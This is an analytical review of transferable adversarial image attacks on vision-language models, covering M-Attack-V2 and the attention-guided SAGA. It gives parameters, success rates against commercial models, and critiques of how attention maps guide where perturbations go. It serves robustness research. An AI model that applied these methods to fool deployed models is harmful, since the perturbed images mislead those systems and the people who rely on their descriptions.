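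If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\bar\rho = 0.05$, one crop has a variance of 1. Ten crops lower the bound to 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145, and a hundred lower it to about 0.06. It cannot fall below 0.05, however many crops are used. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the first ten crops, and the attack uses $K = 10$.

Zhao and colleagues seem mistaken in interpreting the second term as directions that the crops share and averaging preserves. What the crops have in common is already in $\mu$, so $\bar\rho$ measures shared error. If the attacker draws the crops independently, the errors are uncorrelated on average and the variance is $\sigma^2/K$.

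The same model allows a rough check on the measurements. If gradients from two single crops have a cosine similarity of $c$, averages over $K$ independent crops should have a similarity of about $Kc/(1+(K-1)c)$. A $c$ of 0.024, which is "close to zero", gives 0.2 for ten crops. Zhao and colleagues measured about the same similarity between steps for their improved attack, M-Attack-V2, although its steadier targets must account for some of the rise.

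### Steadier targets and reused gradients

For the target side, M-Attack-V2 replaces drastic crops with auxiliary targets. The attacker searches the COCO photo collection for the two images whose CLIP vectors are closest to the target image's, and pulls the altered image towards all three. With $u$ for the vector of a source crop, $t$ for the target and $t_1, \dots, t_P$ for the auxiliary images, each source crop's score is

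$$\cos(u, t) + \frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\cos(u, t_p)$$

With $P = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the real target has a weight of 1 and each auxiliary image has a weight of 0.15. All three images undergo only mild changes, such as crops that keep at least 90% of the area, so the goal varies a little but keeps the same subject.

A second theorem compares how far the goal can drift under the two approaches. With drastic crops, the drift is at most $L\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the average change to the pixels and $L$ limits how much the encoder can amplify that change. With auxiliary images, it is at most $L\tilde\alpha + d$, where $\tilde\alpha$ is a much smaller average pixel change and $d$ is the auxiliary images' distance from the target. Because these are upper limits, and the second is lower only if $d$ is small, the theorem makes the idea plausible, but experiments are needed to confirm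 it.

The third addition, patch momentum, is ordinary momentum in the form of a running average of the gradients $g_r$:

$$m_r = 0.9\,m_{r-1} + 0.1\,g_r$$

Momentum gives the newest gradient a weight of 0.1 and one from ten steps earlier a weight of about 0.035. The earlier gradients came from other crops, so reusing them covers more views without extra computation. The attack also divides each value by a running measure of its usual size, which keeps spikes from dominating.

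Zhao and colleagues use four CLIP surrogates instead of three, with patch sizes of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. They chose this combination partly based on its results on three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, which are older than those in the main tests.

### Results on current models

Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 image pairs, with ε = 16 and the lenient bar of 0.3:

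| Target model | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 40% | 44% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 40% | 45% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22% | 24% | 22% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31% | 85% | 87% | 97% |
| Grok 4.7 | 49% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 88% | 92% | 95% |

The GPT-6 models resist M-Attack far better than GPT-4o did, while Claude has gone from one of the hardest targets to one of the easiest. On 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 reached 53% on Astra, 52% on Sol and 61% on Luna, while no earlier attack exceeded 36% on any of the three.

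Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same ranking in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, which tested ten commercial models with a success threshold of 0.5. Average success rates were 2.1% for AnyAttack, 36.2% for M-Attack, 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 65.5% for M-Attack-V2. Their own attack, which also uses random crops but matches vectors from several late layers of the surrogates, reached 77.1%.

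To see which parts of M-Attack-V2 matter, Zhao and colleagues removed them in turn:

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 68% | 58% |
| Without averaging over crops | 57% | 44% |
| Without averaging or auxiliary targets | 49% | 32% |
| Without patch momentum | 70% | 46% |

The full attack's rates here differ from those in the main comparison by 8 points on Astra and 18 on Luna, although the settings appear to be the same. Differences of about ten points on 100 images are therefore weak evidence. The drops of 19 and 26 points from removing both averaging and auxiliary targets are more convincing. Without both, the attack still scores above M-Attack's 40% and 24%, so the new surrogates and momentum may also contribute.

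M-Attack-V2's better results might also come from more computation, since it uses ten crops per step, or 3,000 in total, compared with 300 for M-Attack. It does better after 100 steps than M-Attack does after 500, but it has still used twice as many crops by then (1,000 against 500). A version with two crops per step gives a closer comparison. It took 24 seconds per image, compared with 22 for M-Attack, and still raised success by 13 points on Claude 3.7 and 6 points on GPT-4o.

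Attacks still often fail when the perturbation budget is small. At ε = 4, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 13% of images against GPT-6 Astra, 20% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 19% against GPT-6 Luna. Grok 4.7 was much more vulnerable, at 57%.

### Where the changes land

M-Attack-V2 alters the image more than M-Attack does under the same limit. At ε = 16, the average change to a pixel value rises from about 7.7 units to 9.7, or from 48% of the limit to 61%. People seem not to notice the difference. Zhao and colleagues showed ten participants images from four attacks and asked them to pick the half that looked most altered. They picked 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images and 30% of the M-Attack ones, compared with 84% of AnyAttack's.

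Better directions evidently explain more of the extra success than larger changes do. With ε = 8, M-Attack-V2 changes pixel values by only about 5.9 units on average, yet it succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 51% on GPT-6.1 Sol, more than M-Attack did on either model with twice the budget.

None of these attacks uses an attention map to decide where the changes go. Zhao and colleagues found that the attention of their chosen surrogates concentrates on the main object, but the crops are still placed at random. The crops are also large. If the dog fills a fifth of the photograph, a crop covering half the photograph is at least 60% background. M-Attack's updates use only the sign of the gradient, so a patch of grass with almost no effect on the score changes by as much in one step as the dog's face.

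Kwak and colleagues criticize M-Attack and FOA-Attack for wasting updates. Both methods improve on whole-image attacks, which suggests that some regions matter more than others, but neither is designed to identify those regions.

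## Does a model's attention show which regions are vulnerable?

SAGA replaces M-Attack's random crops with crops chosen from an attention map, on the premise that a small change has more effect where a model's attention is high. Kwak and colleagues tested this by taking one gradient step at a time in randomly chosen regions, and later by running the whole attack with better and worse maps.

### Making the map

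The map comes from an open LVLM's caption of the source image, and Kwak and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-8B by default. Let $A_t^{h,w}$ be the attention weight from word $t$ to the patch in row $h$ and column $w$ at the chosen layer, averaged over the layer's heads (the parallel units that each compute their own set of weights). With $\mathcal{T}$ for the caption's content words, such as "dog" and "grass", the map is

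$$\tilde{A}_t^{h,w} = \frac{A_t^{h,w}}{\sum_{h',w'} A_t^{h',w'}}, \qquad A^{h,w} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \tilde{A}_t^{h,w}$$

The left formula makes each word's weights sum to 1 over the patch grid, and the right one averages them over the words. On a 24 × 24 grid, the average patch value is 1/576, or about 0.0017.

Normalising each word's weights separately can change which patch ranks first, because a word that puts little attention on the image then counts as much as one that puts a lot. Suppose a picture has only three patches. The word "dog" has weights of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 on them, and "grass" has 0.002, 0.004 and 0.014. The first patch has the most attention in total, at 0.062, and the third has the least, at 0.024. After normalisation, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "dog" and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for "grass". These average to 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4, so the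 third patch ranks first.

The attacker computes the map once, from the unaltered image, without using the target text. The dog photograph therefore has the same map whether the attacker wants the model to describe tools or a train.

### One gradient step in each region

For the sensitivity experiment, Kwak and colleagues combined 10 source images with 5 target texts to make 50 pairs. For each pair, they drew 20 random regions and made one gradient update inside each region, for a total of 1,000 samples. They recorded each region's average attention and the change in the loss. The loss here is the surrogates' similarity score, so a larger change means that the image moved further towards the target.

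They then computed the correlation between attention and loss change at every layer of three LVLMs. The correlation was positive at most layers. It was highest at layer 17 of 32 in LLaVA-7B, layer 6 of 40 in LLaVA-13B and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, so the best depth varies by model. The correlation was about 0.3 for LLaVA-7B, higher for LLaVA-13B and highest for Qwen3-VL-8B.

A correlation of 0.3 is modest, with attention accounting for about 9% of the variation in the loss change. If both quantities followed bell curves, a region with above-average attention would have an above-average loss change about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That could still help an attack that makes hundreds of updates.

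The 1,000 samples are not independent, so the result is less certain than a sample size of 1,000 would imply. They come from only ten images, so there are only ten attention maps per model, each used for 100 samples. Random regions of the same image also tend to overlap. With 1,000 independent samples, a correlation of just 0.06 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. If these samples carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the threshold rises to about 0.20. The peak correlations would still be significant, but those in weaker layers might not be. The peaks are probably also a little too high, because Kwak and colleagues picked the best of 32 to 40 layers using the same ten images.

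The correlation is evidence that, at the start of an attack, a step in a high-attention region tends to raise the similarity score more than a step elsewhere. It doesn't show that high attention makes a region vulnerable. The main object could easily explain both the high attention and the larger increase in score, since captions name it and CLIP's summary vector probably depends on it more than on the background. If so, an object detector, or even a box in the middle of the picture, might rank the regions just as well as attention does.

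The experiment also covers only one step, and by the 200th the image and its gradients have changed. The score comes from the encoders, whereas the attacker wants to change the answer of a different model. A high score on the encoders may not predict success on that model. For example, AttackVLM's image-to-text form achieved high similarity on the surrogates, but this did not carry over to the target models.

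### Changing the layer or the model

A more direct test is to run the full attack with different maps. Kwak and colleagues took maps from three layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and kept everything else the same:

| Layer | Correlation with loss change | Success on Qwen3-VL-235B | Success on GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Low | 58% | 36% |
| 17 | High | 63% | 40% |
| 29 | Highest | 63% | 41% |

Success was five points lower with layer 4 than with layer 29 on both target models. This is better evidence for the premise than the correlation, because it comes from complete attacks on models that weren't used to compute them. But the effect is small. The attack kept about nine-tenths of its success rate with the poor map from layer 4, and SAGA likewise loses only a few points when it starts from low-attention regions.

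The choice of model matters even less. Kwak and colleagues compared maps from three models on two open targets:

| Source of the map | Success on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Success on Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 69% | 61% |
| LLaVA-13B | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67% | 63% |

LLaVA-13B's attention map worked slightly better for attacking LLaVA-7B than LLaVA-7B's own map, which should have worked best if a model were most vulnerable where its own attention is highest. But most of the gaps between maps are too small to interpret, since a success rate near 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points even with 1,000 images. An earlier version of the paper had 65% instead of 63% in the bottom right cell, which made a map from the target's own model family look like the best choice for attacking Qwen3-VL-235B.

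Maps from Qwen3-VL-8B gave the highest success rate on four of the five closed models, while LLaVA-13B's did better on GPT-4.1. Averaging over several surrogates helps a lot when computing gradients, but averaging the maps of all three models did not improve on Qwen3-VL-8B alone. The averaged map had a correlation of only about 0.3, the same as LLaVA-7B's, so averaging apparently diluted the best map with two weaker ones.

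### Attention as explanation

Before LVLMs existed, researchers were debating whether attention shows which inputs matter to a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that, across a range of language tasks, attention was often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction.

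This is possible because attention only sets the proportions in which a model mixes the tokens' contents, called value vectors. Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 1 and 0, and weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.8. Swapping the first two weights makes the second token the most attended one, but the sum is still 0.8.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just its attention weights. They proposed four tests, such as comparing learned attention with uniform weights and checking how much it varies between training runs. They found alternative weights that gave the same predictions, but these performed poorly in a diagnostic test that reused frozen attention weights, so the learned weights contained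 useful information that the alternatives lacked. These experiments used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers inside LVLMs.

An attacker needs attention only to rank regions better than chance, even if it doesn't explain the model's answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises a more practical objection, questioning why anyone would use attention to find the most important inputs when saliency methods are designed for that purpose. The objection is especially strong here because the attacker already has the gradient of the surrogates' score. Summing the gradient magnitudes within a region should predict the outcome of the sensitivity experiment much better than attention does. The best reason to use attention anyway is that it may help the attack transfer to other models. A gradient reflects the quirks of the surrogates, while an LVLM's attention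 may indicate which parts of a picture LVLMs in general use to write a caption. This is plausible, and the layer comparison is consistent with it, but the correlation can't support it because the score it uses comes from the encoders.

### What happens when the attended region is removed

If a model relies on the regions with high attention, removing them should change its answers. *AnswerMap* (2026) tests this on questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly. The experiment divided each image into 64 cells, turned the eight highest-ranked cells grey and asked the question again. The table gives the share of answers that changed, for questions about text in images (TextVQA) and about objects and their relations (GQA):

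| How the cells were ranked | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention combined with gradients | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention at the best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| At random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

AnswerMap ranks regions by cutting the image into horizontal and vertical strips, showing the model each strip alone, and asking whether it contains what the question is about. Ranking by attention instead did better than chance on TextVQA but not on GQA. Combining attention with gradients roughly doubled attention's effect on TextVQA, which fits the argument for saliency methods.

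These figures may understate how good SAGA's maps are, because SAGA uses the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. *AnswerMap* also reports how often a map ranks the cell the model itself points to higher than a randomly chosen cell. Attention maps did so 38% of the time with the 4B model, which is worse than chance, but 63% of the time with the 8B model.

Removing a region is also different from perturbing it. The model may need a street sign to answer a question, but small changes to the sign may not be an efficient way to make it describe zebras. An empty patch of sky may be irrelevant to the original caption but a good place to add features of another object. The deletion test is evidence about which regions the model uses, and that use is one possible reason a region might be vulnerable.

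Medical models show a similar weakness. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) hid small patches of X-ray images one at a time. Every LVLM tested failed at least one of three checks on its heatmaps, while ordinary X-ray classifiers passed all three. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.001 and −0.012) between simple attention measures and whether an answer was correct. This second result is less relevant to an attacker, since attention could locate the right region even when the model gives a wrong answer.

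### Patches with high attention and little content

One reason for these poor results is the visual attention sink, an image token that receives a large share of attention whatever the question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended strongly to the same few patches, mostly in the background, whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Blocking these patches had little effect on the model's performance, while blocking the same number of random patches lowered it significantly.

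Language models have similar sinks in text, often at the start-of-sequence token. The usual explanation is that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head must assign weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. A sink's key vector gives it a high score for almost any query, but its value vector is small, so it adds little to the head's output. A sink with a weight of 0.5 and a value of length 0.02 contributes 0.01, while a patch with a weight of 0.05 and a value of length 1 contributes 0.05. An attention map shows the weights, not these contributions.

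In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) traced visual sinks to keys that point in the same direction as the text sink's key. On 20 images, they copied the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, which then took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. Tokens given a random key of the same length took at most 9%. Removing the shared direction from the real sinks' keys reduced those sinks' share to zero.

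The researchers then cleaned the attention maps by editing the sinks' keys. They used a set of large photographs with questions about a small object, and checked whether the most attended patch lay on that object. They counted a token as a sink if it was outside the object and had at least 100 times the average attention:

| Model | Sinks' share of attention within the image, at the layer where it is largest | Top patch on the object, before cleaning | Top patch on the object, after cleaning |
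|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0% | 41% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% | 16% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% | 28% | 23% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8% | 60% | 59% |

In the four models with strong sinks, the top-ranked patch was never on the object before cleaning. Cleaning hardly changed these models' answers, and in Qwen3-VL-8B 99% stayed the same. The freed attention went back to the text sink, not to the object, so the object rose in the ranking only because the sinks no longer outranked it. By contrast, Google's Gemma 4 models use information from their sinks, and cleaning changed their output.

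SAGA takes its maps from Qwen3-VL-8B by default and has no step that removes sinks. Qwen3-VL-8B had about four sinks per image, so each held about 17% of the attention within the image. Without a sink, an average region covering a tenth of the image would hold only about 3%. A region with even one sink would therefore outrank almost any other, including one that covered the object.

However, sinks may be a smaller problem in SAGA's setting. The 66% comes from the layer where sinks are strongest. Kwak and colleagues chose their layer for its correlation with loss change, which may have steered them away from layers with strong sinks. Zhang and colleagues' figures also imply about 7,000 image tokens per photograph, far more than in SAGA's 224 × 224 pixel images. The positive correlation and the layer comparison both suggest SAGA's maps contain some useful information, though cleaning them might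 make them more useful.

Some sinks do carry information. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that sinks arising in the vision encoder were strongly associated with the image's main object, such as a cat or a person. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), these are different tokens from the language model's sinks. The language model makes little use of the encoder's sinks, and its own are nearly identical from one image to the next. An attacker can still misjudge location from an informative sink, because the sink summarises content from a wide area and may not lie on the object.

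### Layers and heads that locate objects

A map's quality also depends on which heads it comes from. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that maps averaged over many heads and layers were sparse and noisy, but that a few heads reliably picked out the object a text described. They searched for these heads with 1,000 pairs of images and descriptions. They first discarded heads that put little of their attention on the image (less than 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B). Among the rest, they looked for heads whose attention formed compact clusters, as measured by the spatial entropy

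$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

Here $P(C_i)$ is cluster $i$'s share of all the patches with above-average attention. The entropy is 0 for a map with one cluster and about 0.69 for a map with two equal clusters. Three heads were enough to locate objects well. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, using them located the right object in 86.5% of cases on a standard test, compared with 87.0% for Shikra-7B, which was trained specifically to output object locations.

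The two best heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B are in layer 14, close to layer 17, which Kwak and colleagues use. Other work also finds that the useful depth varies between models. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) disabled tokens and attention links to see which parts of a model affect its answers about location. Very few heads mattered, and they were concentrated in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and the middle to late layers of InternVL-3.5. *SAGE* (2026) reports that attention responds to the prompt in the middle layers, while the sinks stay the same across prompts.

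SAGA's best layers roughly match this pattern. They are early or in the middle for the two LLaVA models and late for Qwen3-VL-8B, which uses the same family of language model as InternVL3.5-8B. This supports the idea that attention correlates with sensitivity because both follow the main object.

Kwak and colleagues varied the layer and the model but always averaged over all the heads in a layer, so their maps mix heads that follow the object with heads that serve other functions. A map from a few well-chosen heads should follow the object more closely. Whether it would also improve the attack depends on whether the object is the best place to change the image.

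## Why might the order in which regions are changed matter?

Kwak and colleagues give two reasons not to use all 300 steps on the region with the most attention, even if small changes have more effect there. Each pixel value can reach its limit in as few as 16 steps, and the rest of the picture still supports the true description. A dog with an altered face, for example, still has a body, legs and a tail. The attacker therefore has to move to another region at some point and needs a rule for choosing it.

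### What the other regions still show

To measure how much information remains when parts of a picture are missing, Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced some of InternVL3.5-8B's image tokens with an average token and asked the model to list the objects it saw. With all tokens intact, it named the target object 83.3% of the time. Replacing the 48% of tokens that a gradient-based method ranked as most influential lowered this only to 59.5%. Replacing the tokens that overlapped the object, roughly a tenth of the total, lowered it to 33.2%. The model probably still named the object a third of the time because other tokens carried traces of it. Context alone is a less likely explanation, because the researchers had excluded photographs in which the model still named the object after they painted it out.

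Many of these traces seem to lie beside the object. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment on LLaVA-1.5 with objects that filled 2% to 4% of the image. Replacing the tokens at the object's position, about 13 out of 576, removed the object from 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Also replacing the ring of tokens around it raised the figure to 72%.

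The idea of moving from the most important region to the next is older than LVLMs. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017) used it in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing* to outline whole objects with a classifier trained only on labels such as "dog". The classifier's heatmap covered only the dog's head. They erased the top 20% of the heatmap from the training images and retrained the classifier, which then relied on the body. They repeated this until too little of the object was left to recognise. SAGA follows a similar progression, but without retraining a model or recomputing its map.

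### When order can make a difference

Redundancy is a reason to alter several regions, but not to alter them in a particular order. The target model receives only the finished image, so order can matter only if changing one region affects the changes the attacker later makes in another. If two regions don't overlap and each adds to the score independently, the gradient in the second is the same whatever the attacker did in the first. Altering the dog and then the grass therefore produces the same image as altering them in the opposite order.

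Order therefore depends on interaction, which *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) defines using game theory. With just two regions, the interaction is the effect of changing both minus the sum of their separate effects. If altering the head raises the score by 0.05, altering the body raises it by 0.04, and altering both raises it by 0.12, the interaction is 0.03. Under a simplifying assumption, the interactions within a perturbation $\delta$ add up to

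$$\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives how much changing one pixel value alters the slope for another.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) proves that multi-step attacks tend to produce large interactions, so order could well matter in an attack of 300 steps. But it also finds that perturbations with larger interactions usually transfer less well. An order that works better on the surrogates may rely on interactions that don't occur in the target model.

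### How softmax redistributes attention

Kwak and colleagues base their argument for a particular order on attention. Suppose the hotspot has a share $m$ of the attention on the image, and altering it reduces that share by $\Delta$. They assume that only the raw scores inside the hotspot change, which they call the local-effect approximation. A patch $j$ outside the hotspot then keeps its raw score $z_j$, and only the sum in the softmax's denominator changes, from $Z$ to $Z'$:

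$$a_j' = \frac{e^{z_j}}{Z'} = a_j\,\frac{Z}{Z'}$$

Every patch outside the hotspot is multiplied by the same ratio. Together, these patches had a share of $1-m$ before the attack and have $1-m+\Delta$ afterwards, so the ratio is

$$\frac{Z}{Z'} = \frac{1-m+\Delta}{1-m} = 1 + \frac{\Delta}{1-m}$$

The gain of each patch is therefore proportional to the attention it already had:

$$a_j' - a_j = a_j\,\frac{\Delta}{1-m}$$

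For example, suppose four regions have shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and altering the first halves its share to 0.20. Then $\Delta/(1-m)$ is 0.20/0.60, or one third, so the others rise by a third to 0.40, 0.267 and 0.133. They keep their ranking, and the second region now has the most attention. The table continues the example, with each attack halving the share of the region it alters:

| Region | At the start | After altering region 1 | After altering region 2 | After altering region 3 |
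|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.267 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.267 | 0.356 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.178 | 0.227 |

This is why one map made beforehand might be enough. The original list and a freshly computed map give the same choice for the first three regions. They differ on the fourth because region 1 again has the most attention by then. Changing region 1 again may achieve little if its pixel values are already at their limits, so the original list could still be the better guide. Experiments are needed to compare fixed and recomputed maps in practice.

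### What happened in 1,000 attacks

Kwak and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 pairs of images and target texts, using attention maps from layer 29 of Qwen3-VL-8B. They defined the hotspot as the 10% of patches with the most attention, the next-salient region as the next 10%, and the coldspots as the remaining 80%. They altered only the hotspot, continued until the attack converged, and measured the average attention per patch before and after:

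| Region | Before | After | Change | Change the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 0.00684 | 0.00345 | −50% | – |
| Next-salient region | 0.00174 | 0.00249 | +43% | +32% |
| Coldspots | 0.00111 | 0.00142 | +27% | +32% |

The predictions in the last column follow from the averages. The map has 576 patches, so the 10% of patches in the hotspot held about 0.39 of the attention before the attack and 0.20 after it. The rule predicts a gain of 0.195/0.606, or about 32%, everywhere else.

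Both other regions gained attention, as the rule predicts, but each next-salient patch gained 2.47 times as much as each coldspot patch, compared with a predicted 1.57 times. The coldspots still received about three-quarters of the total gain because they cover eight times the area, so attention moved towards the next-salient region only when measured per patch.

Kwak and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.409 between the predicted and actual changes outside the hotspot, and a correlation of about zero when they attacked random regions instead. These figures are hard to interpret because, according to their description, they averaged both changes over everything outside the hotspot. The shares always sum to 1, so the regions outside the hotspot must together gain exactly what the hotspot loses. The prediction would then be right for every image, whether or not the rule was true, and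 the correlation would be 1, not 0.409.

The reported p-value of $2 \times 10^{-70}$ is far too small for a correlation of 0.409 across 1,000 images, so the researchers probably calculated something else. The p-value would fit about 1,700 data points, which could mean that most images contributed two, one for the next-salient region and one for the coldspots.

The separate correlations for the two regions are more useful. The correlation for the coldspots was 0.702, but this partly follows automatically from the coldspots taking up most of what the hotspot loses. The correlation for the next-salient region was 0.363, so the prediction accounts for about 13% of the variation in that region's gain. The rule describes the average attack fairly well but individual attacks poorly.

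The zero correlation under random attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. A random region away from the hotspot that covers a tenth of the image holds only about 7% of the attention. If it lost half of that, attention elsewhere should rise by less than 4% under the rule, and other changes in the map could easily hide a gain that small.

### Why the gains were unequal

The rule predicts the same percentage gain for every region outside the hotspot, but measured attention rose 43% in the next-salient region and 27% in the coldspots. Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that the next-salient region absorbs more attention than their approximation predicts. If the map came from a single softmax, raw scores outside the hotspot must have changed too. Relative to the coldspots, raw scores would have fallen by about 0.9 in the hotspot and risen by about 0.1 in the next-salient region. The approximation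 is therefore rough, but most of the change in raw scores was still in the hotspot.

Changing one region can also change the scores of others. The image encoder mixes information between patches, so altering the dog's face also alters the vectors for the patches around it, which are probably often part of the next most salient region. A patch's raw score also depends on the query vector for the word being written. If the attack makes the model write "scissors" instead of "dog", the query changes, which can change the score of every patch in the image.

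Averaging can produce unequal gains even if the approximation holds exactly. Kwak and colleagues' maps average over many attention heads and over the words of a caption, each with its own softmax. In this example with two heads, altering the hotspot halves its share in both, and the rule holds exactly within each head:

| | Hotspot | Next-salient region | Coldspots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.525 | 0.10 → 0.175 |
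| Head 2 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.45 |
| Average | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.35 → 0.488 | 0.25 → 0.313 |

In the averaged map, attention rises by 39% in the next-salient region and by 25% in the coldspots, similar to the measured figures. The head that attends most to the hotspot redistributes the most attention, and it also attends more to the next-salient region than to the coldspots. The measured averages can't show how much of the gap comes from averaging and how much from changes outside the hotspot.

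The random attacks are a more serious problem for the local-effect approximation. If altering a region changes only that region's raw scores, an attack that lowers the scores of a region outside the hotspot should raise the hotspot's share of attention. In Kwak and colleagues' experiment, the hotspot lost attention under random attacks as well, and most of that attention went to the coldspots. They conclude that the redistribution is predictable only if the attack is confined to the hotspot. But the approximation is not specific to hotspots. In the correlation test, the random regions did not overlap the hotspot. If they did not overlap it here either, changing one region affected the scores of another.

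Disturbing an image may blur its attention map, lowering high-attention patches and raising low-attention ones. This could explain the random result, but not the result of the hotspot attacks. The next-salient patches began at 0.00174, almost exactly the average for the whole map, so blurring should have left them about where they were. Their rise to 0.00249 suggests that altering the hotspot has a more specific effect than blurring.

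An altered region can also gain attention. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot using camera images and instructions, with an adversarial patch in the top-left corner of the image. The patch drew a disproportionate share of the attention away from the robot arm and other important objects, while a patch of random noise had little effect. Under the softmax rule, if a corner's share rose from 0.05 to 0.40 and no other scores changed, every other region would lose 0.35/0.95, or about 37%, of its attention. SAGA has a term that raises similarity to the target text but none that pushes attention away from the hotspot, so the 50% fall that Kwak and colleagues observed might not occur with another kind of perturbation.

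### Does moving attention mean moving the attack?

Even a perfect rule for how attention redistributes would not show that the next-salient region is the best place to alter next. That conclusion also assumes that a region becomes more vulnerable as it gains attention. Kwak and colleagues' sensitivity experiment did not test this assumption, because it compared different regions of unaltered images. They could test it by altering the hotspot first, then comparing how much the score rises after a single step in the hotspot, the next-salient region or the coldspots.

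There are also two reasons to doubt the assumption. First, under the softmax rule, a sink outside the hotspot would gain attention in the same proportion as any other patch, but the visual sinks that Kang and colleagues studied barely affect the answer. Second, a shift in Qwen3-VL-8B's attention can't by itself make the next step more effective on the CLIP surrogates. At best, it indicates which changes will transfer to other LVLMs.

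The gains may also be much smaller than they appear on the maps, because Kwak and colleagues rescale the attention on the image to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives a tenth of its attention to the image and the rest to the text, and the four regions from the earlier example have raw weights of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. If lower scores in region 1 halve its share of the image's attention, most of the attention it loses goes to the text. The other three regions each gain only about 2.6% in raw weight, but 33% after rescaling. A region that looks like the new hotspot on the map may therefore have almost the same influence on the answer as before.

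An earlier version of the paper linked attention shifts to success more directly. Kwak and colleagues compared attention maps before and after each attack and found that SAGA images with higher similarity scores had larger shifts. M-Attack and FOA-Attack showed no consistent relationship. However, success could have caused the larger shifts rather than the reverse. Each map is averaged over the words the model produces, so the map could change because the model describes tools instead of a dog. That possibility doesn't explain why the other two attacks lacked the pattern.

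SAGA's order doesn't depend on redistribution. The rule preserves the ranking of the regions not yet altered, so it produces the same order as working down the original map. An attacker who thought attention never moved could also choose this order, moving to the second-best region once the best region's pixel values reached their limits. High success rates for SAGA therefore can't confirm the redistribution argument. Testing whether order matters requires attacking the same regions in different sequences.

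## How does the stage-wise attention-guided attack work, and how often does it succeed?

In SAGA, the attacker sets the whole schedule before changing any pixels. The attacker asks Qwen3-VL-8B to describe the source image, turns the attention at layer 29 into a map, and uses the map to list rectangular regions. The attacker then runs an iterative attack on three CLIP models, restricting each step to one region from the list.

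### Building the list of regions

Kwak and colleagues divide the attack into $N$ stages. At stage $n$, they take the top $n/N$ of the patches by attention and select up to $k$ regions with the highest regional attention. With their default settings of $N = 10$ and $k = 3$, this gives 30 regions. The 300 steps divide equally among them, so each region gets a block of 10 steps and each stage gets 30. On a map of 576 patches, the stages widen like this:

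| Stage | Patches considered | Number of patches | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top 10% | 58 | 1–30 |
| 2 | Top 20% | 115 | 31–60 |
| 5 | Top 50% | 288 | 121–150 |
| 10 | All | 576 | 271–300 |

Widening the area doesn't remove the hotspot from it. A patch in the top 10% can receive changes at any stage, while one in the bottom 10% mostly has to wait for the last 30 steps. (The boundaries are a little blurred, because a rectangle around high-attention patches can include some lower-ranked ones.)

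SAGA limits the overlap between the three regions of a stage to an IoU of 0.3. Without this limit, the regions could be almost the same rectangle, since shifting the best one slightly barely changes its average attention. Two regions of equal size can still share up to 46% of their area, and a small region can lie entirely inside one that is more than 3.3 times as large.

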